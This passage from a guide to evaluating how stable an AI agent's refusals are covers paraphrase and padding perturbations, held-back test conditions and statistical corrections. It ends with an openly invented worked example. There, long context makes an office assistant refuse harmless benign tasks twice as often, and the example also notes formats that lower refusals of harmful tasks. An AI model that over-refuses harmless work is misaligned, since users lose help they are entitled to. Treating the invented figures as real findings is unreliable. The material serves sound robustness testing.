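
They recommend the average for developers who want to know how robust a model is, and the maximum for those who can choose one instruction and keep it. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, a version of Falcon with 7 billion parameters reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged only 17%. A third measure combines them:

CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)).

For Falcon this gives 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32.

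The worst case is the minimum refusal rate for harmful tasks and the maximum for their benign twins. The combined measure isn't useful for refusals, because an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful tasks.

Mizrahi and colleagues estimated averages for OpenAI's models cheaply by choosing a random paraphrase for each example and repeating the whole test 20 times. An evaluator who samples perturbations this way can state how much refusals change on average, within a margin of error, but only for inputs like those the generator produces. The average change in actual use may be different, because a perturbation that makes up a tenth of the sample might be very rare in practice.

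To estimate the maximum, they tested all the paraphrases on 10 examples, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the remaining examples. They then used McNemar's test to compare the original instruction with the best paraphrase, and 26 of 40 differences were significant. They apparently picked the best paraphrase on the same examples they used for the comparison, so some of these differences are probably exaggerated. They advise developers who choose a prompt by its results to check it on new examples.

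The evaluator also needs this check after picking the worst format from a fixed list of ordinary ones. If the low refusal rate persists with new items and new runs, the evaluator can claim that at least one ordinary format lowers the refusal rate, but not how often users would encounter that format. If no format on the list has a large effect, one outside the list still might.

### Perturbations held back

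If developers repeatedly adjust an agent to do well on the same suite, the results will gradually overstate its robustness. The evaluator should therefore set aside some perturbations until the end and use them only once.

The held-back set should contain different types of text from the main suite, not just new texts of the same types. For example, it could use session histories when the main suite uses manuals and logs. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 four types of padding, the changes in its exam answers correlated between types at an average of only 0.37 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.24 on short factual ones. Noise lowers these figures somewhat, but an agent that is stable with one type of text could still be unstable with another.

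The same precaution applies to items. Kaplan first tested seven tendencies and chose the two that showed the clearest changes. Because that choice depended on the results, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

### A complete example

The following suite and its results are invented. A company wants to know whether its office assistant, an agent that handles email and files, keeps its refusals stable.

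The suite has 150 tasks that the agent should decline (50 harmful, 50 borderline and 50 out-of-scope) and a benign twin of each. Eight conditions add 2,000 or 50,000 tokens of padding, taken from museum guides or server logs, before or after the request. Two more conditions change only the formatting, one by presenting the request as a numbered list and the other by returning the tool outputs in JSON. Each task runs 15 times unchanged, 5 times in a second unchanged block and 5 times in each of the ten perturbed conditions, for a total of 21,000 runs. Each padded run of a task uses a different padding text.

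Before starting, the evaluators set a margin of 3 points. They also decide that if a condition's p-value is below 5% but the result is not significant after Holm's correction, they will repeat the test with new runs of both the condition and the baseline. They hold back two perturbations: a long session history and a different order of tool descriptions.

The table shows refusal rates, with the change from the baseline and its 95% confidence interval in brackets. The right-hand column shows how often the agent completed the twins it accepted.

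| Condition | Tasks to decline | Benign twins | d′ | c | Accepted twins completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0% | 6.0% | 2.84 | 0.14 | 91% |
| Unchanged, second block | 90.4% (+0.4; −1.3 to 2.1) | 5.7% (−0.3; −1.7 to 1.1) | 2.89 | 0.14 | 91% |
| Numbered list | 89.2% (−0.8; −2.5 to 0.9) | 6.4% (+0.4; −1.0 to 1.8) | 2.76 | 0.14 | 90% |
| Short server log after the request | 87.9% (−2.1; −3.9 to −0.3) | 6.2% (+0.2; −1.2 to 1.6) | 2.71 | 0.18 | 91% |
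| Long text, average of four conditions | 95.0% (+5.0; 3.1 to 6.9) | 12.0% (+6.0; 3.8 to 8.2) | 2.82 | −0.23 | 90% |

On average, the agent is robust to the numbered list. The intervals for both groups lie inside the 3-point margin, which is evidence that any average effect is small, rather than just a failure to find a significant one.

The short server log appears to lower refusals, and a difference at least this large would have a 2% probability if the log had no effect. But this is one of 20 tests, which cover ten perturbations on two groups of tasks. All eight tests of long text pass Holm's correction. That leaves 12 tests, so the next result needs a probability below 5%/12, or 0.42%. The server log's 2% is too high, so the evaluators repeat the test as planned. The new difference is −0.3 points, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to 1.2, and they attribute the original fall to chance.

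Long text lowers the agent's threshold for refusing. The agent refuses more of the tasks it should decline, but also twice as many of their harmless twins. The criterion c falls by 0.37 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.47), while discrimination d′ hardly changes. Refusals rise by similar amounts with both types of text and in both positions, so length is the likely cause. Other explanations are unlikely because the agent still completes the twins it accepts and cites missing information in only 3 of 100 sampled refusals of twins.

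The extra refusals of harmless tasks are concentrated in a small group of twins. The evaluators use half of the runs to find the 15 twins with the largest increases and the other half to measure the increase for those 15. Their refusal rate rises by 31 points, and most of these twins involve passwords or medication. When the evaluators run the same check on tasks that the agent should decline, they find no group whose refusal rate clearly falls.

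Results from the held-back perturbations are consistent with this account. With the long session history, the agent refuses 94.3% of the tasks it should decline and 11.6% of the twins. With the tool descriptions reordered, the rates are 90.2% and 5.8%. The company can conclude that long contexts make its assistant refuse more often in general without making it better at recognising what it should decline.
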